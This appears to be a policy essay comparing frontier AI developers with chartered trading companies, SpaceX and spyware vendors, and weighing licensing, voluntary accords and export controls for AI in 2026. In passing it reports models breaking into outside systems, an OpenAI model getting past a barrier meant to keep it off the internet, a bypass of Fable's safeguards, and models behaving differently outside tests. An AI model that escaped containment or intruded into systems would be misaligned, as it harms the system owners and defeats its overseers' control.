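In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be regulating itself at all. He was responding to Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress across the industry. Karpf notes that Anthropic was then in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applies to everyone suits the leading company. The November delay is harder to dismiss as self-serving, since Anthropic imposed it on itself. It came 11 days after the company's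 stock market debut, which raised $81 billion according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Karpf's objection does not depend on Amodei's motives, because a company that is free to slow down when it chooses is also free to speed up.

### The authority they lack

None of the four companies has the legal authority that a charter gave. They cannot make treaties, raise taxes or wage war, and no law gives them an exclusive right to train models. When their models entered other companies' systems, the developers had no government commission like a privateer's to excuse the intrusion. NSO claimed the legal immunity of its government customers, but an American appeals court rejected the claim.

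AI developers can still help governments exercise authority by contracting with them. When an intelligence officer uses a model to sift intercepted messages, the officer has the legal power to intercept them, and the company provides the model and sets its terms of use. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about such terms.

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore meet both conditions for separate treatment, because they have the capacity and a real share of the freedom to decide. Google also has the capacity. It has given less public evidence of how it uses its freedom, but nothing suggests that it has less freedom.

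### The argument from company-states

The history of the chartered companies suggests an argument about where this could lead:

1. Private firms hold capabilities that only states used to hold or could authorise.
2. The home government comes to depend on those firms.
3. Rivalry with other states makes the government reluctant to restrain them.
4. Restraint therefore comes late and at a high cost.

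Nobody seems to have worked out the whole argument for AI. Marcuzzi and Terzi make it for space launch and mention AI in one sentence, as another field where the same dynamics could apply. In that sentence, they cite their own 2019 article, which predates all of today's frontier models.

Chesterman uses the phrase "silicon sovereigns" to describe the heads of technology companies and their unchecked power. He compares today's technology giants with the East India Company of the early nineteenth century, which he says controlled half of global trade and had its own army. The trade figure is probably much too high, since even in 1820 the Company carried at most two-thirds of British trade with Asia. Chesterman accepts that technology companies may lack that much economic or military power, but he considers their cultural and political influence arguably greater. His comparison covers social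 media and search as well as AI, so it supports only part of the argument about frontier models.

*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the Company's history directly to frontier AI. In its account, a country comes to rely on a foreign company's models, the company gains the power to set norms there, and the country finally loses its "cognitive sovereignty". The paper is concerned with countries that import AI and cannot audit or reproduce it. They correspond to Bengal, whose rulers admitted the Company as a trader before it took over the collection of their taxes. These countries face a serious problem, but it differs from Parliament's problem of controlling a company based in London, and it calls for different remedies. *The Invisible Charter* proposes fairer access to computing power, compulsory disclosure of how models behave, and a guaranteed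 way to switch suppliers, all of which would help a customer more than a regulator.

Marcuzzi and Terzi say their argument rests on monopoly, a legal vacuum, rivalry between states and state dependence. Frontier AI has no monopolist. Its legal vacuum is smaller than that of space, because AI mostly changes activities that national laws already cover, a point Chesterman draws from Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). A bank that uses a model to assess loans, for example, is still subject to banking law. For AI developers, the argument must therefore rest mainly on dependence and rivalry.

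### Dependence on one company and on all of them

The US government could do without any one AI developer more easily than it could do without SpaceX. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon made its awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it still had three suppliers after it excluded Anthropic. When Elon Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, NASA had no other American spacecraft ready to replace it.

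Replacing all the leading developers at once would be much harder. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leaders. An agency could run one on its own computers without a supplier's permission, which is impossible with a rocket. But a defence ministry would hesitate to rely on a rival state's software, and the lag could matter a great deal if hostile hackers were using newer models. Officials could also commission their own model, but they would be starting from behind and would need the same scarce engineers and computers that the companies already have.

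Having several suppliers protects a government only if they don't all refuse the same thing. The frontier developers compete hard for customers but have similar interests on some questions. Axios reports that all of them signed a letter on pacing the frontier, and Karpf reports that both Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. A government might welcome this agreement on safety, but the same companies could just as easily unite against a tax or a strict licence. Chesterman observes that technology companies have increasingly accepted regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal.

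The government also depends on the companies to learn what their models can do. Marcuzzi and Terzi expect space companies to gain influence over regulation because they will know more about operating in space than any government does. Governments have a similar knowledge gap about AI models that only a developer's staff have used. In 2025 Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of such internal use appeared to be absent, and acknowledged throughout their report that outsiders knew little about it. Anthropic has since voluntarily begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'.

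Chesterman also identifies a financial dependence, because large parts of the economy now rely on these companies' success. British public finance depended on the East India Company in a similar way, and the state rescued the company in 1773. Ministers will hesitate to damage a company that millions of savers own, but this dependence does not give the company a state-level capability, any more than it gives one to a large bank.

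### Whether rivalry protects AI developers

The companies argue that rivalry limits how far anyone should slow down. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how capable AI should become relative to people, but notes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Both companies benefit if officials believe this, which is a reason to look for other evidence but does not make the claim false.

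Rival states may also treat a private company's models as part of its home state's power. Patell and Guest give the example of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played Go better than any human. They quote research which found that Chinese military researchers connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, even though DeepMind was a private laboratory. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly describes Anthropic as having moved early and deeply into American defence work. If the Chinese government counts these models as American strength, American officials have a reason to do the same and to hesitate before weakening the companies that make them.

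The US government has nevertheless been willing to hurt an AI developer. In *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, Daugirdas uses the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk to argue that states still decide how much power private actors have. Similarly, the Chinese government's 2021 crackdown on digital platforms wiped about a trillion dollars off the value of the country's technology companies. Both governments acted while competing with each other over technology.

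The designation is weaker evidence against forbearance than it seems. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting how the armed forces could use its models, so it may have acted partly out of rivalry with other states. Insisting on more military use of AI does not show that a government would accept slower progress.

A clearer counterexample came in June 2026, when the White House shut down Anthropic's flagship models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. The shutdown did not last, and Rojas describes the company's current models as available in early December. This fits Marcuzzi and Terzi's more modest claim that a government in a race is unlikely to sustain a control that sets back its own champion. One short shutdown can't establish that claim, but it shows that a government may act suddenly even when it fears falling behind.

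Governments also hold back for ordinary political reasons. Chesterman mentions that running for office is difficult when technology companies control social media. The Trump administration favoured light regulation as a matter of policy, so it would have made few rules even without a Chinese competitor.

According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues that the United States can adopt reasonable precautions despite its rivalry with China, because it has enough of a lead and enough other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz agrees, although he is much more pessimistic than Amodei about whether careful management can make AI safe. If they are right about the lead, the United States' restraint in regulating AI developers is a choice that Congress could reverse. But the lead might shrink, which would make the precautions harder to defend.

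### Jurisdiction, chips and copies

The East India Company's directors worked in London, but its army was five months away by sea. AI developers have their headquarters and many of their staff in the United States, where a court order can take effect the same day. They command no soldiers and govern no territory, so they could not defy their government as the Company's officers in India sometimes did. Their defence contracts and need for enormous data centres would also make a threat to move abroad less convincing.

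AI developers also need advanced chips and large amounts of electricity. Chesterman cites American export controls on chips as proof that a state can limit who gets the computing power for frontier systems. A government could in principle ration chips or power at home, but, as with grounding SpaceX's rockets, it would deprive itself of the capability it wanted.

Jurisdiction is useful only if the law covers what a company is doing and officials know about it. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the European Union. Most of the texts regulate companies that "deploy" a model, and the researchers found that in most cases the word could cover use inside the company as well as public release. Governments may therefore have more legal power over unreleased models than they have used. How much they have depends on how courts read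 the texts, and officials can use it only if they know the models exist.

The biggest difference between AI and the older cases is how easily AI can be copied. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can run the model, whereas a thief who stole SpaceX's drawings would still need factories and years of test flights. Anthropic evidently takes theft seriously, since the security of its weights was one of its two reasons for the November delay.

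Copies of a model's weights make a government less dependent on the original developer, because someone else can supply the same capability. They also make government control less effective. When the Crown revoked the Virginia Company's charter in 1624, nobody else kept the same powers, whereas a government that closes or takes over an AI company cannot recall weights that have already leaked.

Downloadable models have a similar effect without any theft. If they catch up with a frontier model within months, no company keeps that model's capabilities to itself for long, and restrictions on one developer only delay their spread. This is a strong objection to the comparison with SpaceX, which by one estimate is ten years ahead. It also raises a safety concern, since a dangerous capability would then pass from a few companies that a government can supervise to a very large number of users whom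 it cannot.

### Whether restraint is late

Parliament took more than a century to gain firm control of the East India Company. AI could leave governments far less time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that four years earlier models could barely write one sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the big AI developers. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei's own company contributes to the speed of AI progress, but he is right that political institutions move much more slowly. If a law takes three years to pass, developers could release several generations of models in the meantime.

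Chesterman argues that major changes to global institutions usually need a crisis. The United Nations, for example, followed the Second World War. He accepts that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows that countries can act swiftly without such a catastrophe. In January 2026 he wrote that AI had not yet produced evidence of its potential for harm as visceral as the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

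The break-ins of that summer were far smaller than any of those events, but they changed some minds. According to Axios, Altman said the break-in involving OpenAI's models was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training. By the end of September, the leading developers had also signed voluntary commitments with the White House.

This response was much quicker than any in the Company's history, and it followed break-ins rather than a famine. But most of it depends on the companies continuing to agree to it. Anthropic loosened one safety promise in February when it judged that keeping it would do no good, and Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

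The claim that restraint comes late and at a high cost is therefore still unproved for AI. In this argument, delay results from dependence, and the US government does not yet depend on any one AI developer as it does on SpaceX. Its dependence could deepen quickly if agencies build their daily work around one company's models, because switching suppliers would then mean rebuilding that work as well as buying a new product.

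### The four kinds of firm compared

The comparison below describes the chartered companies at their height and the other firms in late 2026. SpaceX belongs in two columns. "State dependence" means the home government's dependence on the firm, except for spyware vendors, whose foreign customers often depend on them more than their home governments do.

| | Chartered companies | Launch companies | Spyware vendors | Frontier AI developers |
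|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route to power | A crown or parliament delegated it | Governments outsourced launch, then private investment and Starlink expanded it | They sold hacking tools to governments that could not build them | They developed it privately, building on public research |
| Reach of home law | Weak in Asia, because letters took months | Strong, through licences and launch sites | Varies, because vendors move and rename themselves | Strong over staff and offices, weaker over unreleased models |
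| Number of rivals | Few or none at home, several abroad | Two for the main US military launches, neither now flying its large rocket | Many | Several at home, with Chinese developers some months behind |
| Ease of copying | Hard without ships, forts and capital | Very hard, and likely to take years | Moderate, because experienced staff can start again | Hard to build from scratch, easy to copy once the weights leak |
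| Depth of state dependence | Deep, in public finance and the government of India | Deep, and most acute for flights to the space station | Slight for the United States, greater for customers without their own hackers | Slight for any one developer, greater for all of them together |

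## Licensing: permission with conditions

Under a licensing regime, the law forbids an activity to everyone, and a regulator lifts the ban for one applicant at a time, usually with conditions. A blacklist, by contrast, leaves the activity lawful for every firm that isn't on it. The trading companies' charters were time-limited licences. The United States has licensed private rocket launches since 1984, but as of December 2026 it doesn't require companies to get a licence before releasing an AI model.

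### What counts as a licence

Several weaker arrangements resemble licensing. A useful test is what happens if the regulator never answers. An applicant for a licence must keep waiting, because the activity is still illegal. Under each of the following, the firm can go ahead:

- Registration: the firm tells the government who it is and what it does, and officials cannot turn away a complete form.
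- Disclosure duty: the firm must publish or report certain facts, such as test results, whatever they show.
- Audit: an outsider checks the firm's work against a standard and reports the result.
- Voluntary pledge: the firm promises to behave in a certain way and risks only its reputation if it doesn't.

A power of recall falls between these and a licence. The firm can release its product without permission, but an official can order it off the market afterwards. The official has to notice that something is wrong and may have to defend the order in court, whereas an applicant for a licence has to show that its product is safe enough.

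Licensing works for drivers because the test covers skills that an examiner can observe, the examiner knows how to drive, and the state loses nothing by failing a bad driver. All three conditions are harder to meet for rockets and AI models. Nobody can observe in advance that a rocket will not hit a town, the people who best understand a new design tend to work for the company that built it, and the government may badly need a rocket that it ought to ground.

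### How the United States licenses launches

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires governments to give private space activities "authorization and continuing supervision". A separate 1972 convention makes a country liable for damage on the ground abroad caused by rockets launched from its territory, even if a private company owns them. A government that lets a company launch therefore takes on some of the company's risk, which gives it a financial reason to check the rocket first.

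The treaty left each country to decide how to do this. When Space Services, a Texas company, launched a small private rocket in 1982, no single agency was in charge, and the State Department treated the flight as an export that needed a licence. The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 made the Department of Transportation responsible for licensing launches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of the department that regulates aircraft, took over this work in 1995. The law requires the FAA to promote the launch industry as well as protect the public, so the regulator has a stake in the success of the firms it inspects.

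Before granting a licence, the FAA examines the rocket's safety, its payload, its effect on the environment and the company's ability to pay for an accident. It also asks the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies whether the flight would harm national security or foreign policy. The law gives it 180 days to decide. One licence can cover many flights over up to five years, but the company must meet the conditions on each flight.

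The main safety standard limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to 1 in 10,000 per launch. The company calculates how likely the rocket is to fail at each point in the flight, where the debris would land and how many people would be there. If all 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025 had been exactly at the limit, the expected total for the year would have been 0.0165 casualties, or about one every 60 years at that rate. The result depends on assumptions about the rocket's reliability, which are least certain for a new design, but an FAA engineer can check the assumptions and redo the calculation.

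The FAA also estimates the largest loss that an accident could plausibly cause, and the company must insure itself up to that amount. The law caps this requirement at $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property. A 1988 law allowed the government to cover up to $1.5 billion (before inflation) of claims above the insured amount if Congress voted the money, so taxpayers could bear part of the cost of a catastrophe.

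### Enforcement against SpaceX

The FAA can fine a company, make it investigate an accident or stop it flying, and it has done all of these to SpaceX.

| Flight | What went wrong | What the FAA did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship prototype, December 2020 | SpaceX launched without showing that the risk from a blast wave was within the limit | Ordered an investigation, with no fine | The next prototype flew within eight weeks |
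| Falcon 9, August 2022 | SpaceX did not submit data for avoiding collisions in orbit | Proposed a $175,000 fine | SpaceX paid |
| First full Starship, April 2023 | The rocket wrecked its launch pad and broke up | Grounded Starship and required 63 corrective actions | Starship flew again in November 2023 |
| Falcon 9, June 2023 | SpaceX used an unapproved control room and skipped a readiness check | Proposed $350,000 in fines | SpaceX disputed the findings |
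| Falcon Heavy, July 2023 | SpaceX used an unapproved fuel depot | Proposed a $283,009 fine | SpaceX disputed the findings |

The two fines for 2023 came to $633,009, which Starlink earned in profit about every hour and a quarter in 2025. Musk still threatened to sue the FAA for overreach when the agency announced them in September 2024, so SpaceX evidently objected to the principle or the precedent more than to the cost.

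Grounding is a much stronger penalty, though it is hard to say how much of the seven-month gap after Starship's first flight was due to the FAA, because SpaceX had to rebuild the pad anyway. Later groundings were shorter. After a Falcon 9 failure in July 2024 led to the loss of a batch of Starlink satellites, the FAA let the rocket fly again about two weeks later, before the investigation had closed, because it found that the fault had not endangered the public.

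The FAA used the same procedure for Starship in early 2025, with a worse result. In January a Starship broke up and dropped debris on and around the Turks and Caicos Islands, forcing airliners to divert. The FAA allowed the next flight while the investigation was still open, and in March that Starship broke up too. The FAA had treated Falcon 9 the same way under the previous administration, so its usual practice may be enough to explain the decision, though political pressure is an obvious suspicion because Musk was advising the president at the time.

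### The loosening of 2025

In May 2025 the FAA raised its limit on Starship launches in Texas from 5 a year to 25. Trump signed an executive order on commercial space on 13 August, ten weeks after the quarrel in which he threatened SpaceX's contracts. *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* directed the Secretary of Transportation to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews of launches and to rewrite or remove safety rules that slowed licensing. Its stated aim was a large increase in American launches by 2030.

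The order applies to every launch company, and new entrants with few lawyers may gain most from simpler rules. SpaceX also gains a lot, since it launches most often and complained loudest about delay. The timing suggests that the administration still wanted more launches despite its anger with Musk. Easing the rules for that reason is close to forbearance, although an administration that dislikes regulation in general might have signed the same order even if the country had no rival in space.

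### What the launch licence leaves alone

The FAA considers whether a flight is likely to hurt people, damage property or harm the country's interests abroad, but not whether the launch company has too much of the market. SpaceX's share of the mass launched from the United States reached 94 per cent while the company mostly complied with its licences.

The licence also does not control how a satellite is used in a war. Officials can object to a payload on security grounds before launch, but the FAA does not decide whose soldiers may connect to Starlink once it is in orbit. A launch licence would not have helped the Pentagon when the service stopped for Ukrainian forces in 2022. Launch licensing therefore controls an activity that can kill bystanders, but it hardly limits the structural power that comes from launching so often.

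Launch licensing has worked fairly well within that narrow purpose. SpaceX changed its rockets and procedures to keep flying, and according to the FAA no licensed launch has killed or seriously injured a member of the public. This record is weaker evidence than it sounds. A thousand launches at the legal risk limit would be expected to cause only 0.1 casualties, so the actual risk could have been several times the limit without anyone being hurt.

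Launch licensing imposes checks before harm occurs, unlike nearly every control on the chartered companies and spyware vendors. These checks have lasted for more than forty years because a company that wants to launch from Florida or Texas cannot avoid the FAA by changing its name or owners. The 2025 order shows that a president can still weaken the checks considerably without repealing the Act.

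Launch companies complain most about delay. In September 2024 SpaceX protested that the FAA would not approve Starship's fifth flight until late November, but the approval came on 12 October. Even a few weeks' delay matters to a company that learns from test flights. But Falcon 9 went from 11 flights a year to 165 under federal licensing, so the system can hardly have reduced US launch capability much.

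### AI rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to launch licensing, though it does not require permission either. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that the Act presumes to carry "systemic risk", mainly those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, must also notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

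The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these duties. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to recall covers only the EU market, so an American developer could comply by withdrawing the model there and selling it everywhere else.

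American states have relied on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Amodei groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported, and none of the three lets an official block a release.

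Congress has not passed a law of its own. In June 2026 a bipartisan discussion draft proposed a federal framework that would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An override would reduce oversight if the federal rules were weaker than the state laws they displaced.

The federal government has arranged voluntary testing instead. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June, directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. This part of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance"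 of new models.

Pillsbury notes that the White House reportedly edited the order in response to industry concerns. Outsiders struggled to judge the resulting scheme because the government kept it confidential. In September, AI policy advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which several developers' models had broken into outside systems, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

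- Internal controls track what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalised self-regulation. Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies taking responsibility.

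It is also doubtful whether the accord changed much, because the companies had already adopted several of the practices, as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Those practices had not stopped an OpenAI model from getting past a barrier meant to keep it off the internet.

The accord had no deadlines at first. A White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, began work in October and told developers to report incidents. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027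 it is to have minimum internal standards in place.

The last commitment is less firm, because the companies only "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every December deadline even if no one has audited a model.

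### Who can stop a release

| Measure | What kind of control it is | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA launch licence, for comparison | Licence | Yes, before the launch |
| EU AI Act | Testing and disclosure duties, with a power of recall | Yes, but only within the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure duty | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure duty, due in 2027 | No |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary testing | No |
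| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | No |

Ten days after Trump's order disclaimed any licensing scheme, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls, which were written for another purpose, to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic staff, and the company disabled both models for everyone in response, as Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the ban after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

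The process had few of the features that make a licence fair. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Amazon had told officials, including the Treasury Secretary, about a way round Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic then got 90 minutes to take the models down. The government did not publish its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. Other developers therefore could not learn from it what standard they had to meet. The government used export controls for much the same reason as in 1982, when officials treated a private rocket flight as an export because no law directly covered the new activity.

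### What the developers have proposed

That June, before the ban, Amodei had asked for a formal power of this kind. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party and a government power to block or reverse releases that posed unacceptable risks. The comparison suggests licensing, since an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it.

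Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover companies that train models using more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator and publish a risk report every six months.

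Anthropic recommends those duties outright, but it presents the power to block models only as "possible approaches". An agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

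This is not a licence, because a developer that had filed its reports could release a model without waiting for anyone's approval. The framework does suggest licensing the evaluators, which would give the government some control over who does the checking.

OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds the two sharply different because the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. In its review of that plan, the institute adds that most of the institutions the plan needs do not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to build many of them.

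### The case for licensing AI models

Chesterman observes that a few AI companies decide what to build, how fast to build it, what safeguards to use and when to release it. Competition pushes each of them to hurry. A licensing requirement would bind all of a country's developers, so a careful company that waited would not lose domestic customers to a careless one. Voluntary pledges cannot guarantee this, because any signatory can leave.

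Requiring permission before release matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers under its control. A developer that has published its weights cannot switch off the copies others have downloaded, so ordering a recall would come too late. The argument for advance permission is weaker for hosted models, since a quick and lawful shutdown might prevent most of the same harm while delaying releases less.

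Under a licensing law, companies would also know what they had to prove and have a right to appeal. The June ban showed that the government will stop a model when it is alarmed enough, even without a suitable law. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, told Axios that such interventions felt "very ad hoc".

### The objections

Critics worry that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Amodei said that Anthropic would put "substantial financial backing" behind its proposals, and Karpf objects to giving such influence to the company winning the race. The size thresholds partly address this concern, because they would exempt start-ups with little revenue. They would help less when a company had just reached the threshold, because it would have to build a compliance department that its larger rivals already had.

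Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI argues that "regulation should never come from industry", comparing this to keeping referees separate from players. Government needs some restraint too, because an administration in a dispute with a developer, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic, could use a licence to punish it. Anthropic therefore suggests requiring the agency to go to court, treat equally capable models alike and act only on listed violations. Under the last safeguard, however, officials who thought a model unsafe could do nothing if the developer and its evaluator both judged it safe.

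A review that took the FAA's full 180 days could last longer than a model stays at the frontier. Fable 5 was on sale by 12 June 2026, and Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that commercial pressure would instead make any check before release happen too quickly. She would rather have a capable agency assess each company's strongest models every quarter.

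Her proposal fits the incidents of 2026 better than a release licence does. Several of the models that broke into outside systems were still in testing, so no release licence would yet have applied to them. The flaw in Fable's safeguards came to light after the model was in use, so a check made only at release could have missed it.

The lack of an agreed test may be the hardest objection to answer. The FAA can compare a calculated risk with a fixed limit, but nobody has an equivalent figure for the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. Computing thresholds are easy to check, but they measure the scale of training rather than the model's danger. Anthropic says that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The National Security Agency's classified test may be the nearest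 thing to a usable standard, but it covers only hacking, and its secrecy makes it difficult to challenge or improve.

Amodei accepts that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, but he thinks the risks are now clear enough to regulate. That seems right for hacking, where officials can watch a model break into a test system. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a model might behave differently outside the test. A regulator could start by basing licences on hacking risk alone, though companies would then have less reason to work on other risks.

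A national licence also applies only within the country that issues it, and Chinese developers publish capable models that Americans can download. "You're only as safe as the least safe model on the market", Gleave told Axios. Rocket licensing has less of this problem, because a Chinese launch does not make rockets available to the public.

In November, Amodei expanded his proposals for legislation to include evaluators working inside the companies and "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit would regulate research as well as releases, so officials would need to know what was happening inside a company long before it had a product to show them. According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, people outside Anthropic received the ideas with little enthusiasm.

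The politics could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders support a bill on AI's risks. The president, who has told the companies to police themselves, would still have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override a veto.

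## Export law: deciding who abroad may have the capability

An American licensing law for AI models would need a vote in Congress, but the president already has wide powers over exports. The Commerce Department used those powers in June 2026 to bar foreigners from accessing two Anthropic models. Export law lets a home government decide which foreigners may have a capability, while the firm keeps developing it and selling it at home.

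### List, licence, check and penalty

Officials list controlled items, defining them by technical features such as a chip's processing speed. A company that wants to send a listed item abroad checks whether it needs a licence for that destination and customer, and applies for one if it does. Emailing a controlled design to a foreign customer also counts as an export, and under American law so does showing it to most foreign citizens inside the United States.

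Applications also give officials a record of the trade. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states with common control lists. *Export Controls and Spyware*, a September 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says its members should ask applicants to state the item, its quantity and value, the buyer, the final user if that is someone else, and the intended use. Officials can then refuse the sale, or approve it with limits on how the customer may use the item and who else may have it.

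Anyone who wilfully breaks the main American export law faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, and a company can lose its right to export entirely.

An export control does not restrict what a firm or its own government does with the capability at home. Greece, Spain, Hungary and Poland all belong to Wassenaar, yet according to Fidler all four used spyware on domestic political opponents. An export control also does not bind a supplier in another country, unless that country has a similar law or the supplier relies on parts and tools from the country imposing the control.

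### Satellites on Chinese rockets

In the 1990s China's Long March rockets offered a cheap way to launch American-built communications satellites, but they were unreliable. One destroyed a Hughes satellite in January 1995. In February 1996 another, carrying a satellite built by Loral, veered off course seconds after lift-off and crashed near the launch site, killing at least six people. Insurers wanted to know why the rockets had failed before they covered more launches, and engineers from both American companies helped the Chinese find out.

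Satellite launchers and long-range missiles share much of their technology, so advice about a failed launch can also improve a missile. Loral's review committee gave the Chinese its findings on a failed launch without a State Department licence. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that Loral and Hughes had both passed on information that made Chinese rockets more reliable. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million to settle the government's charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed in 2003 to pay $32 million.

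In October 1998, before the Cox committee published its report, Congress passed a law moving communications satellites from the Commerce Department's list, which covers items with civilian uses, to the State Department's munitions list. The change took effect in March 1999. Television satellites then came under the same export rules as missiles, even when the buyer was an ally, and American engineers needed approval for detailed technical talks with foreign customers. Even a foreign-built satellite was subject to American export controls if it contained a single listed American part.

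American export controls gave European manufacturers a reason to do without American parts. The French company Alcatel and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, marketed satellites that they described as containing nothing on the US munitions list, and one of them, ChinaSat 6B, flew on a Long March rocket in 2007. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, estimated that the controls cost its industry $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009. The association was lobbying for a change in the law, and demand for satellites had also slumped when the telecoms boom ended, so the controls probably explain only part of the loss.

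Avoiding American parts was harder than expected. In 2013 the State Department fined Aeroflex, an American supplier, for exporting electronic components without the right licences. Some of the components had gone into European satellites that were supposedly free of American export restrictions, and Thales Alenia Space gave up the product line.

In January 2013 Congress let the president take commercial satellites off the munitions list, and most of them moved back to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. The ban on sending them to China, even for launch, stayed in place.

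That ban stopped American satellites from flying on Chinese rockets, as Congress wanted, and it has lasted more than 25 years. But it came three years after the engineers had shared what they knew. Long March rockets had no outright failure between late 1996 and 2011, and China was soon building communications satellites for countries such as Nigeria and Venezuela. Most of the commercial damage came from applying rules aimed at China to everyone else as well. The 2014 reform suggests that Congress could have imposed the ban alone, with much less damage.

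### Israel's spyware licences

Israel treats spyware as a defence export. A 2007 law requires vendors to get the defence ministry's permission before marketing a product abroad and again before selling it, so NSO could not take on a foreign government as a customer unless the Israeli government agreed.

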